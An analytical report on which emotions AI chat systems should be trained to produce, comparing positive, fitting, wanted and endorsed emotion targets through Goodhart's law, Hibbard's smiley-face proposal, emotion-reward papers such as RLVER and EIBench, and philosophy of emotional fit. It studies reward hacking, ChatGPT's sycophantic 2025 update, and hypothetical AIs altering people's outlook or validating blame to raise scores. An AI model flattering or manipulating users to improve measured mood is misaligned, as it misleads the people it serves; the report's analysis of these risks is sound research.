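# Specifying appropriate rather than maximally positive emotion in AI objectives

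## Four things an AI system could be told to aim at

Developers can train an AI system by scoring its replies on how they leave people feeling. These systems are mostly chatbots built on language models, and many people now bring them private troubles as well as practical questions. The developer has to choose which feelings to reward. The simplest choice is pleasant ones, so that the score rises as people feel better. A developer could instead reward emotions that fit what has happened to the person, emotions the person wants to have, or emotions the person would approve of on later reflection. All four aims concern people's feelings, and whether AI systems have feelings of their own is a separate subject.

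### How an objective enters an AI system

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training for ChatGPT. The model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies, some written by humans and some by existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer presents a prompt, the model writes replies, and a set of reward signals rates each one. An update then makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A reward is only a number attached to a reply, and training makes whatever raises that number more common, whether or not the model understands what the number stands for.

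The objective therefore depends on which signals the developer picks and how heavily it weights each one. OpenAI's list includes correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the reply.

Users' emotions can serve as a training signal. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) is about chatbots that help users complete tasks. A simulated user, which is a program playing the person in the conversation, responds to each candidate reply with a next message and an emotion. The reply gets +1 if the emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative, and training favours replies that do better than the alternatives. *RLVER* (2025) uses a finer scale, with a simulated user's emotion score from 0 to 100 as the reward.

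### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A score of this kind is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which developers want but cannot observe, from the proxy reward, which they can compute from human ratings, another model's ratings or an automatic check. It defines the "proxy gap" as the true value of a reply minus its proxy value. The gap does little harm early in training, when high scores and good replies tend to go together. It becomes harmful when training pushes the model towards unusual replies that score well for superficial reasons.

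Institutions have the same problem. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. For example, in 2009 the New Zealand government tried to relieve crowding in emergency departments by setting a target for hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Hospitals had largely met the target by 2012. *New Zealand's emergency department target*, a study of four hospitals, compared the reported length of stay with the total stay, which includes time in short-stay units. The reported stay fell after the target came in and was still falling in 2011 and 2012. The total stay fell only from 2008 to 2010 and then levelled off in all four hospitals. Most of the difference came from greater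 use of short-stay units, where patients were still in the hospital but their time no longer counted towards the reported stay.

Some of this was gaming. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, found hospitals discharging patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, and stopping the clock on patients who had not moved. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, add that targets tend to produce real progress at first, in addition to the gaming, which critics of targets often leave out. The six-hour target was only a proxy for preventing inappropriately long waits, but it was useful for a while.

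*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows with a small calculation how checking a proxy beforehand can fail. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, on which the replies score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, which rank the two common replies correctly but give the highest reward to the rare reply, which is the least acceptable.

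Anyone who samples the model before training will see nothing wrong. Reward and acceptability rise together (the correlation is about 0.88 on these figures) because the rare reply hardly ever appears. If training fully maximizes the reward, the model gives only the rare reply. Average reward then rises from 0.55 to 0.64, while average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update trained partly on a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which suggests that people can like a reply that doesn't make them feel good. Before the launch, most automatic evaluations and a small user trial had looked fine, though some expert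 testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company blames several changes in combination, not the thumbs data alone.

A suspicion of this kind can also go beyond the evidence. The agency that runs Medicare in the United States stopped using patients' survey answers about pain management to help set hospital payments, because physicians worried that the questions pressured them to overprescribe (CMS, 2016). The agency said in the same announcement that there was no empirical evidence of such an effect. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so someone still has to show that it has operated in a given case.

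### Kind, strength, valence and object

Comparing the targets requires finer distinctions than good and bad feelings. An emotion has a kind, such as fear, anger or sadness, and a strength, which separates irritation from fury. It also has a valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels to the person who has it. Hope and pride usually count as positive, and fear and shame as negative.

It normally has an object too. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, gives the case of a woman who fears an approaching bear. She may notice her heart racing, but her fear is about the bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) calls the bear the "particular object" of her fear and danger the "formal object", the property she implicitly ascribes to the bear by fearing it. On one influential list, anger represents slights and sadness represents losses.

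An emotion can be mistaken because it has a formal object. Fear of the bear fits if the bear is dangerous. Tappolet points out that when a person fears something harmless, it is the fear that ought to change, since there is no danger for it to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* distinguishes fit in this narrow sense from whether a feeling is prudent or morally obligatory.

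Valence carries no information about any of this. Sadness over a death and sadness over a misread text message can be equally unpleasant while they last, and a system that tracks only valence cannot treat them differently.

A person can feel low without feeling low about anything in particular. Philosophers disagree on whether such moods have no object or take the whole world as their object. If they have no object, it is hard to say what would make them fitting, so an instruction to produce fitting emotions gives an AI system little guidance about them.

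### The four targets in one notation

Let s be a person's situation, e the emotion they feel after the system's reply, v(e) the valence of that emotion, and d the distance between two emotions. This notation is specific to this report.

- The positive-emotion target: maximise v(e).
- The fit target: minimise d(e, F(s)), where F(s) is the set of emotions that fit the situation and d measures the distance to the nearest of them.
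- The wanted-emotion target: minimise d(e, w), where w is what the person says they want to feel.
- The endorsement target: maximise P(A | e), the probability that the person, after reflection, approves of having felt e.

A system can only partly influence e, through its reply, because what the person feels also depends on sleep, relatives and many other things. In training, each formula would have to be averaged over the emotions that a reply might lead to.

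The formulas also require different information. Valence depends only on the feeling, so a system could do well on the positive-emotion target without knowing what had happened to the person. The fit target requires the facts of the situation and a standard for judging which feelings they warrant. For the wanted-emotion target, the system can ask people what they want to feel, provided that they know and answer honestly. Endorsement is the most demanding target because it usually requires predicting a judgement the person has not yet made. The system would receive only a proxy for each of these quantities, and it could cheat on each in a different way.

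Whoever builds the system also has to choose how d measures the distance between different emotions, such as grief and anger or grief and numbness. Subtraction works only between two strengths of the same emotion.

### A worked example: two weeks after a death

Suppose a woman whose mother died two weeks ago writes to an AI assistant. Her sadness is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. A sadness of 7 would fit her loss, she says she wants to feel 5, and in a year she would approve of having felt anything from 6 to 8. These numbers are invented to make the targets comparable.

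To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose sadness is the only emotion and each point of it lowers valence by one point, so that v(e) = −e. Suppose also that the chance she approves is 1 when sadness is between 6 and 8, and 0 otherwise.

| Sadness after the reply | Valence (higher is better) | Distance from what fits (lower is better) | Distance from what she wants (lower is better) | Chance she approves (higher is better) |
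|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −9 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | −8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | −7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | −6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The four targets differ. The fit target is 7, and the wanted-emotion target is 5. Any level from 6 to 8 meets the endorsement target equally well. The positive-emotion target is 0, where this scale ends, but it would be joy if the scale extended that far.

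At the start, though, a reply that brings her from 9 to 8 is an improvement by every target, so nobody could tell from a kind message that slightly eased her grief which target the developer had chosen. The targets disagree further down the scale. Going from 7 to 6 is worse by the standard of fit, better by her stated wish, and no different by her later approval. Going from 6 to 5 gives her exactly what she asked for but loses her later approval.

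A sadness of 0 does badly on every standard except valence. It is 7 points from the fitting level, while her initial 9 was only 2 points away, and it is also further from her stated wish than the 9 was. An assistant that talked her out of her grief altogether would have done worse on both measures than one that never answered.

The way a developer measures valence can make this more pronounced. On the three-step scale in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, a sadness of 9 and a sadness of 6 would both count as negative and score −1. A reply that eased her sadness from 9 to 6 would score no higher than one that did nothing, and the system would gain only if it got her out of sadness.

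Suppose instead that the death has barely sunk in and she feels a sadness of 3, with everything else as before. Less sadness would still score better on the positive-emotion target, but more sadness would score better on the other three. An assistant with any of those three targets would have a reason to make her feel worse, perhaps by asking about her mother instead of changing the subject. Many people would find that alarming in software, even if they would think it natural in a friend.

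The three alternatives can also be far apart. They fall between 5 and 8 in the example because of the numbers chosen for it. A woman in the worst of her grief might well say that she wants to feel no sadness. Then w is 0, and the wanted-emotion target is the same as the positive-emotion target on this scale.

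## The positive-emotion target, from Hibbard's proposal to emotion scores as reward

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a version of the positive-emotion target in 2001 in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal. He expected people to eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and he wanted those machines to be safe. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argued that laws would not make them safe, because no fixed set of rules could define how such a machine behaves. He preferred to choose the emotional values that reinforce its learning.

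### The smiley-face argument

Hibbard proposed that developers first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

A machine built this way is rewarded according to how a recogniser classifies people's looks and sounds, which is only a proxy for their happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the risks of advanced AI, criticised the plan on this point in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether the recogniser would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling humans. If it did, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces to obtain its reward.

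Hibbard (2006) replied in an email to several mailing lists that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

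Yudkowsky answered in his essay *Magical Categories* with an argument about learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" classifies each image as yes or no, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each new labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, leaving 2^(N − n) after n examples. In any real training set, n is negligible compared with N.

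Suppose the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces. A concept that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them could then both match all the labels. Which one the system learns depends on how it generalises.

The counting argument is not enough on its own, because it applies equally to cats, and computers recognise cats in photographs they have never seen. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the claim that a powerful machine will meet, or create, cases quite unlike its training examples, where a person's sense of what counts as a smile draws on values that nobody put into the labels. He illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he admits he could never trace to a source. In the story, researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed their test on a hundred new photographs. It then failed the Army's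 own tests because every tank photograph had been taken on a cloudy day and the network had learned to detect clouds.

The reward in Hibbard's 2001 plan comes from the recogniser, so the plan can fail even though a machine able to run a galaxy could probably tell a smiley face from a person, as Hibbard argued. If developers hard-wire a crude recogniser, the machine can get the same reward for either, even if it can tell them apart. Hibbard's argument therefore depends on the recogniser being as good as the machine it rewards, but his original plan called for "relatively simple machines" to do the recognising.

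Hibbard had already revised that part of his proposal in a 2004 paper. He suggested that the recogniser keep learning, with its judgements of happiness reinforced when the people it currently recognised as human agreed with them. This would help keep the recogniser up to date, but it would also give the machine an incentive to produce agreement. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would mass-produce whatever its concepts counted as programmers saying yes.

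### Changing the person to suit the target

An anonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen, and suggested instead a machine that puts a drug in the water supply and leaves everyone profoundly content. In that case people look happy because they are, so the recogniser makes no mistake.

Hibbard later conceded an error of this kind. By then he had changed his goal from happiness to "long-term life satisfaction". A machine would have to value this in all other intelligent minds as a condition of being more intelligent than a human. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credits the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejects the smiley-face argument, but calls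 it moot now that he has admitted what he considers the true error.

The two objections need separate remedies. If a machine has learned the wrong concept of happiness, a better recogniser helps, and a perfect one solves the problem. But even a perfect recogniser does not stop a machine from altering people. A person's emotion e(s, p) depends on their situation s and their own makeup p, and the positive-emotion target rewards v(e(s, p)), where v scores how positive the emotion is. A machine can raise that score by improving s or by changing p, and v is accurate in both cases.

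For example, suppose a person's satisfaction is how well their life is going minus how well they expect it to go, each rated out of 10. (Real satisfaction is more complicated.) If their life is at 5 and their expectations are at 8, their satisfaction is −3. An assistant could raise it to 0 by helping them find a better job that brings their life up to 8, or by persuading them to expect only 5, which takes a few evenings of conversation. Measured satisfaction equals true satisfaction throughout.

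An AI system doesn't need superintelligence to make people happier by changing their outlook, and doing so isn't always sinister. A good friend may tell a perfectionist to expect less, and people pay therapists to help them change how they react. An AI system that never altered anyone's outlook would be a poor companion to someone in trouble. But the positive-emotion target gives equal credit for talking someone out of an impossible standard and for talking them into a bad marriage, if they end up equally content.

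### How RLVER turns a mood into a reward

Current developers have replaced Hibbard's face recogniser with a language model that plays the user. *RLVER*, from a team at Tencent, is a clear example because it publishes its scenarios and prompts. Each simulated user has a name, age, occupation, hobbies and way of speaking. A background describes the problem they want to discuss, how it developed, what they have tried and whom they are in conflict with. They also have a goal for the conversation, usually a heart-to-heart talk, and a hidden intention that they may hint at but must not reveal.

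The model in training gets a much simpler prompt, which says that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". After each reply, the simulator works out what the model meant to convey, whether the reply suited the user's purpose and hidden intention, and what the user would think and feel in response. It then moves the 0-to-100 emotion score up or down by at most 10 points. The user's next message depends on the new score, so a user in the lower range answers coldly, and one who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye.

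The conversation ends at that point, when the score falls to its minimum, or after a set number of turns (at most 10 in the main text, but 8 in an appendix). The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 70 gives a reward of 0.7.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others, known as the Sentient Benchmark. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which writes out its reasoning before each reply. The share of simulated users who left fully satisfied rose from 2% to 42%, and the share who ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. The trained model also did better in casual conversation and lost very little mathematical ability.

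RLVER calls its rewards "verifiable", a word researchers normally use for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Here a language model estimates how an imaginary person would feel, and there is no separate fact to check the estimate against. The team does report that the scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire on relationships and with ratings of empathy. But the same language model played the users in both training and testing, so the rise to 79.2 mainly shows that the trained model learned to please the kind of simulated user it was trained with.

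### What the hidden intention adds

RLVER's score is not a pure measure of pleasantness. The simulator's instructions define it as a mixture of the user's emotion and how much they are enjoying and taking part in the conversation. It also depends on the hidden intention, which comes from a list of eight. The number of training scenarios for each is in brackets:

- wanting the other person to agree that they are not at fault (66)
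- wanting help to reflect on themselves and grow (66)
- wanting a critical analysis of what went wrong (66)
- wanting deep empathy instead of mere comfort (64)
- wanting someone to listen attentively while they pour out their feelings (63)
- wanting to understand why other people acted as they did (60)
- wanting advice that really helps (58)
- wanting sincere praise for something specific they did (57)

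None of these is just a wish to be cheered up. A simulated user who wants a critical analysis should feel worse if the model only flatters them, so the reward can favour telling that user an unwelcome truth. This improves on rewarding smiles because how pleasant the user feels now depends on whether they got what they wanted.

When a user wants to hear that they are blameless, the simulator has to judge whether a reply suits that intention, but its instructions don't tell it to check whether the user was in fact blameless. If the user had treated a colleague badly, a model that gently told them so would probably get a lower reward than one that agreed with them. The user's relief would count in full, even though guilt might be the fitting emotion.

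A further experiment tested how much the hidden intention matters. The standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses what they wanted. The team also built a stricter user who reveals less and whose mood improves only when the model explicitly addresses the goal. Given the same set of supportive replies, the standard user reacted positively to 52.4% and the stricter user to 33.1%.

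Training with strict users produced a worse model than training with standard ones. The best version of the model scored 66.4 after training with strict users and 79.2 after training with standard users. Even when strict users did the testing, the scores were 44.7 and 59.6. The team's explanation is that a small model rarely satisfies a strict user by chance, so it gets too little reward to learn from. Making the score depend more on what the person needs may therefore make training slower or less effective.

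As one would expect, the trained model gave praise more often, and its attempts at deeper empathy rose more than eightfold, while advice remained rare. The little advice it gave had lowered users' scores before training but raised them afterward, which suggests that the model had also learned to time it better.

### Valence labels and realistic endpoints

The chatbots in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* are trained with a reward closer to pure valence. The reward includes a number, +1, 0 or −1, that condenses seven emotional states of the simulated user, among them satisfied, excited, dissatisfied and abusive. The training program compares several possible replies to the same message. It subtracts the group's average from each reply's number and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the group's spread.

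Suppose one of four replies leaves the user neutral and the other three leave them dissatisfied. Their scores are 0, −1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The neutral reply gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. A reply can therefore earn a high reward without making the user happy, if the others were worse. If all four replies have the same effect, the program discards them and learns nothing from that turn.

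A second reward depends on whether the chatbot completed the user's task. Overall, the added emotional signals improved task success and users' ratings, but had mixed effects on how accurately the replies conveyed information. The positive-emotion target seems reasonable in this setting because a user's dissatisfaction is usually caused by the booking system itself, and the task reward keeps a chatbot from scoring well if it charms the user but books the wrong hotel.

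*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a fall in distress instead of a rise in happiness. Its simulated user has a score from 0 to 100 for negative emotion and another for the relationship, which covers trust and willingness to engage. Each scenario has reference values on both scales for the starting state, a realistic success and a clear failure. On each scale, ending at the starting value earns 0, success earns +1 and failure earns −1, and values in between earn proportional scores. The reward is the average of the two scores earned.

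In an example with invented numbers, the woman whose mother died two weeks ago starts with a negative-emotion score of 90. Success is a score of 40 and failure is 100. If the conversation lowers her score to 65, halfway to success, the emotion half of the reward is 0.5. If her score rises to 95, halfway to failure, the emotion half is −0.5. Below 40 it stays at 1, however much better she feels.

The table compares this reward with the other two. For RLVER, it treats the emotion score as 100 minus her distress. It shows the three-step label before any comparison with other replies.

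| Distress at the end | *RLVER*: score divided by 100 | *All Learning*: three-step label | *EIBench*: emotion half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.10 | −1 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.35 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.60 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters most for someone who is grieving. Removing the distress that remains at 40 earns another 0.40 under RLVER's reward and a full step under the three-step label, but nothing in EIBench. An angry customer who has been refused a refund is unlikely to leave delighted, so Zhu and colleagues chose endpoints they considered plausible for each scene. As a result, a model gets no extra reward for pushing the user towards bliss.

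Even so, the endpoint describes what a good conversation can realistically achieve, which may differ from what the loss warrants, and there is no penalty for going past it. The rules for setting these values also require that success in every scenario mean less negative emotion than at the start. If the death had barely sunk in, so that more sadness would be fitting, EIBench could not represent that increase as a good outcome.

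Zhu and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen3-8B, another small model, and its average score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 100 is success. When a different language model played the users, the score started at nearly the same point but rose only to +16.6, so part of the gain was specific to the simulator used in training. They also had 42 people play the users and make 4,416 comparisons between pairs of models. The resulting human ranking of 15 models correlated at 0.82 with the main simulator's. Because these people were acting out somebody else's distress, their judgments are weaker evidence than the reactions of people who are really upset.

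Before any training with emotion scores as reward, all 15 models scored below zero in scenes where the user presses for something the model should refuse. In one scene, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, though the limit is 14 days. Qwen3-8B repeated the policy in almost the same words every turn, and the customer ended up angrier. After training that rewarded better feelings, it did what most people would call good service: it asked what had gone wrong with the product, offered a credit and offered to request a fix, all within the rules.

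Another scene of this type is harder. Lin is furious with her friend Sam, who she thinks belittled her promotion at dinner. The model plays Wei, a friend of both who wasn't at the dinner. Wei knows that Sam's mother is in hospital but has promised not to tell. Lin wants Wei to condemn Sam and drop him from a weekend trip. The model is instructed not to do this after hearing only one side of the story, but the reward depends only on how angry Lin is and how far she trusts Wei, so the model would lose no points for giving in if Lin calmed down.

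### The case for rewarding good feelings

The positive-emotion target is easier to defend than the smiley-face example suggests. Distressed people who write to a chatbot usually want relief. A man having a panic attack wants to be calmed, not to discuss whether his fear matches the danger. In many ordinary cases, the same response also satisfies all the targets, as it did at the start of the bereavement example. A developer might reasonably choose the simplest target and handle the exceptions separately.

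Valence is also much easier to measure than fit. A person can report how they feel without proving anything about their circumstances, and a simulator can estimate it after every reply. This frequent feedback helps. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the final state, their model reached −4.9 instead of +22.4. To judge whether Lin's anger fits, the system would need to know what Sam said and what he meant by it, which nobody in the conversation knows. The target also covers moods that aren't about anything in particular, since the person still feels bad and would like to feel better.

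Replacing the target with fitting emotion raises a moral problem. A company would have to decide which emotions its customers ought to have, and some of them would disagree. Trying only to make people feel better avoids some of this judgement about their grief or anger, but not all of it, because calming someone who is angry for good reason also takes a side.

The strongest philosophical support for the positive-emotion target comes from hedonism, the view that only pleasant feelings are good in themselves and only unpleasant ones are bad in themselves. A hedonist can agree that fear is useful near a bear, because it helps a person survive to feel pleasure later, but values fitting emotions only as far as they lead to better feelings overall.

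Hedonism doesn't support the rewards that developers now use, however. It is about how everyone affected feels over their whole lives, while RLVER's reward depends on one simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation. If a reply soothes someone tonight but leaves them lonelier next month, a hedonist has to count the loneliness too. Hibbard tried to fix this by moving to long-term life satisfaction, which remains difficult to train on because the reward may arrive months after the reply that produced it.

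A hedonist also has to take a different view of the two objections to Hibbard's plan. Molecular smiley faces are a disaster on any theory, since nobody feels anything. The drug in the water supply is harder for a hedonist to condemn. If it works and has no bad effects later, people feel wonderful for the rest of their lives. Hibbard calls it an error for a machine to modify people to satisfy them, but his note doesn't explain why, and a consistent hedonist might see nothing wrong with it. Anyone who still objects to the drug needs a reason that doesn't depend on how pleasant it feels. One such reason is that these people are delighted although nothing delightful has happened to them.

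## Emotions that fit the situation

Delight that comes only from a drug in the water supply doesn't fit the situation, so under the fit target an AI system would get no credit for producing it. People often judge feelings this way, as when they tell a frightened friend that a dog is harmless or an embarrassed one that the blunder wasn't that bad. But they also call a feeling inappropriate when it does no good or is unkind, so a developer who writes "appropriate emotion" into an objective has to decide which of these objections the term covers.

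### Fitting, useful and right

In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson accused much of moral philosophy of confusing two of these judgements. One is whether an emotion fits its object, which they compare to whether a belief is true. The other is whether feeling the emotion is morally acceptable. Suppose a woman envies a rival who has something good that she lacks. Her envy fits, because envy presents the rival as better off in just this way. A critic may accept that and still think it wrong of her to feel envy. Even if the criticism is fair, her envy still fits, because the rival still has what she lacks.

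D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) discusses two of their clearest cases. It may be wrong to be amused by a racist joke, but the joke can still be funny. A parent whose spouse has just died may owe it to the children to hold back some grief, but the death is no less sad.

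Whether an emotion is useful is also separate from whether it fits. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason imagines a demon who will torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable. Admiring it would spare you the torture, but it still wouldn't deserve your admiration. Similarly, the woman in the earlier example, whose mother died two weeks ago, would probably sleep better if she were less sad, and an assistant can truthfully tell her so. But if it told her the loss was smaller than she thinks just to help her sleep, it would mislead her about what she has lost.

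An emotion can be good to have even when it doesn't fit. *Rational Sentimentalism* (Olson, 2023), a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book of the same name, describes their treatment of a well-known case in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Guilt doesn't fit, since he did nothing wrong, but D'Arms and Jacobson think he is admirable for feeling it. An assistant that aimed for fitting emotions would have a reason to argue him out of his guilt as fast as it could, though many people would be uneasy about a driver who was persuaded by the end of the evening.

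### Kind and strength

An emotion can be the wrong kind, such as joy at another person's misfortune, or the right kind but too strong or too weak. According to Mason, an emotion fits only if its strength is proportional to the degree to which its object has the relevant property. Somebody who is only slightly ashamed of something very shameful feels the right emotion too weakly.

Suppose the grieving woman is also furious with the hospital, whose staff did everything they could. No amount of this anger fits, so its fit target is 0. Her sadness is the right kind of emotion and only somewhat too strong, at 9 where 7 would fit. A reward that marked both emotions "inappropriate" would treat them alike, though she needs to hear different things about each.

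The strength of an emotion includes how much it affects a person's attention, desires and plans, as well as how bad it feels. In one of Mason's cases, Tony correctly sees that something is mildly dangerous, but his fear is out of proportion because he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. When people say "it wasn't that embarrassing" to someone who vows never to show her face again, they are partly criticising her preoccupation and her plans. A single rating of sadness therefore wouldn't distinguish between two mourners who both report a 7, even if one can still listen to her children and the other can't.

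### Whether fit is a kind of accuracy

Many philosophers of emotion think that fit is simply accuracy. Naar, in *The Fittingness of Emotions*, gives four arguments that this leaves something out.

One of Naar's arguments starts from the idea that whatever makes an emotion fitting is also a reason to feel it. A person's kindness, for example, is a reason to admire her. But the truth of a claim is not by itself a reason to believe it, because that requires evidence. Fit therefore seems to be a relation of support, unlike accuracy. Naar also argues that someone who fears a harmless dog makes two mistakes, misjudging the dog and responding with a fear that nothing supports. He could have made the first mistake without the second, just as someone could overrate a saucer of mud without wanting it.

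Another argument is that an insult can make retaliation appropriate, seemingly in the same way that it makes anger appropriate, even though retaliation doesn't represent anything. The remaining argument is that an emotion can be appropriate in one sense and inappropriate in another, as when someone admires a man who is secretly a fraud but whom all the evidence suggests is admirable. Accuracy doesn't have two senses like this, since a belief can't be true in fact and false from the believer's point of view.

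These arguments vary in strength. Someone who thinks that fear is simply a way of perceiving danger will count only one mistake in the case of the dog. Mason's example of Tony is harder to explain away, because Tony's perception is accurate but he still overreacts. Mason concludes that an emotion fits if it represents its object accurately and if good reasons support what it moves the person to do.

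The argument from evidence matters most for a developer. Suppose the grieving woman feels guilty because she thinks she missed an early symptom, but the doctors know that spotting it would have made no difference. Her guilt is mistaken, though reasonable given what she knows. If the target is based on her evidence, the assistant should leave the guilt alone, but if it is based on the facts, the assistant should try to reduce the guilt, most obviously by helping her find out what the doctors know. The second version seems better here, but the assistant usually knows only what she has told it.

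D'Arms and Jacobson separate the moral assessment of an emotion from its accuracy. Yao accepts this for duties and consequences, since a duty to the children has no bearing on how sad a death is, but argues that other moral assessments do bear on fit. In a story by the philosopher Iris Murdoch, a woman looks down on her daughter-in-law as vulgar and noisy. She then reflects that she herself is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She reasonably takes the fault in her own character as evidence that her contempt may be inaccurate.

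Judgements of fit also depend on what is worth caring about. A bear is worth fearing only if being mauled is bad. That assumption is so widely shared that it goes unnoticed, but other assumptions about what matters are less widely shared. D'Arms and Jacobson accuse the philosopher Gabriele Taylor of the moralistic fallacy for suggesting that anger is never justified because it is wrong to be so concerned with one's due. On Yao's reading, if getting one's due has no real importance, then anger always exaggerates a loss and is inaccurate by its own standard. One can reject that view because one holds different values, but it involves no fallacy.

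If Yao is right, the facts about a situation don't determine the set F(s) of fitting emotions without a view of what matters. The figure of 7 for the mourner depends on such a view. Traditions that recommend detachment from worldly things, such as Stoicism and some forms of Buddhism, might set it lower. A company that built 7 into an assistant used by everyone would be choosing one view of what matters over others.

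It would also need a way to find out which emotions fit. Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson leave this obscure. They defend anger by pointing to a human concern with how people act. This concern is deep, meaning that removing it would be impossible or very damaging, and wide, meaning that many other commitments reflect it. Olson replies that hostility to outsiders may be deep and wide too. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection undermines some universal tendencies, but Olson says it might then undermine anger as well. Ratings from ordinary people could provide a working answer, though they could reflect the same hostility.

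### Writing the target down

A designer who has chosen fit over usefulness and moral duty still has to say whether fit requires an emotion or only permits it. Naar's principle, that whatever makes an emotion fitting gives a reason for it, doesn't settle this, because a reason can favour an emotion without requiring it. Nobody has to laugh at every funny joke, and a person who felt sad about every sad thing in the world would have no time for anything else. Some losses are different, since most people would find it strange if a woman who loved her mother felt nothing at all when her mother died.

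The table shows what an assistant would try to do under several specifications, for a mourner who begins with a sadness of 9 and for one who begins at 3 because the death has barely sunk in. The limits of 4 and 5 are invented, like the original numbers.

| What "appropriate" means | Sadness starts at 9 | Sadness starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit requires exactly 7 | Ease it by 2 | Deepen it by 4 |
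| Fit requires anything from 6 to 8 | Ease it by 1 | Deepen it by 3 |
| Fit permits anything up to 7 | Ease it by 2 | Leave it alone |
| Useful: at most 4, so that she can work | Ease it by 5 | Leave it alone |
| Morally right: at most 5, for her young son's sake | Ease it by 4 | Leave it alone |

The permissive version avoids the alarming instruction to deepen somebody's grief, but it also allows an assistant to numb a mourner completely, because a sadness of 0 satisfies it perfectly. It would still penalize the drug in the water supply, because the situation doesn't permit delight over nothing, but it would allow a drug that left people feeling nothing.

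A situation can also make several emotions fitting at once. Considerations that bear on the same object seem to combine. In Mason's example, somebody breaks an important promise to do a small amount of good. The broken promise counts in favour of guilt, the good counts against it, and the balance determines how much guilt is proportionate. Mason disagrees with the philosopher Barry Maguire, who denies that the facts that make emotions fitting have weights or combine. If Maguire is right, a designer can't calculate an emotion's fitting strength by adding up considerations.

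It would be better to score emotions with different objects separately. Suppose the mother had been in pain for months. Sadness of 7 fits her death, and relief of 4 fits the end of her pain. A designer who subtracted one from the other would get a net sadness of 3 and would instruct the assistant to make the daughter mildly sad, which fits neither fact. With separate scores, if she feels a sadness of 9 and no relief, the gaps are 2 and 4, and the total is 6. But then the assistant gains twice as much by bringing out her relief as by easing her sadness, and she may strongly dislike being told that the death was a mercy. If relief is fitting but not required, its absence doesn't count as a gap, and the assistant has no reason to mention it.

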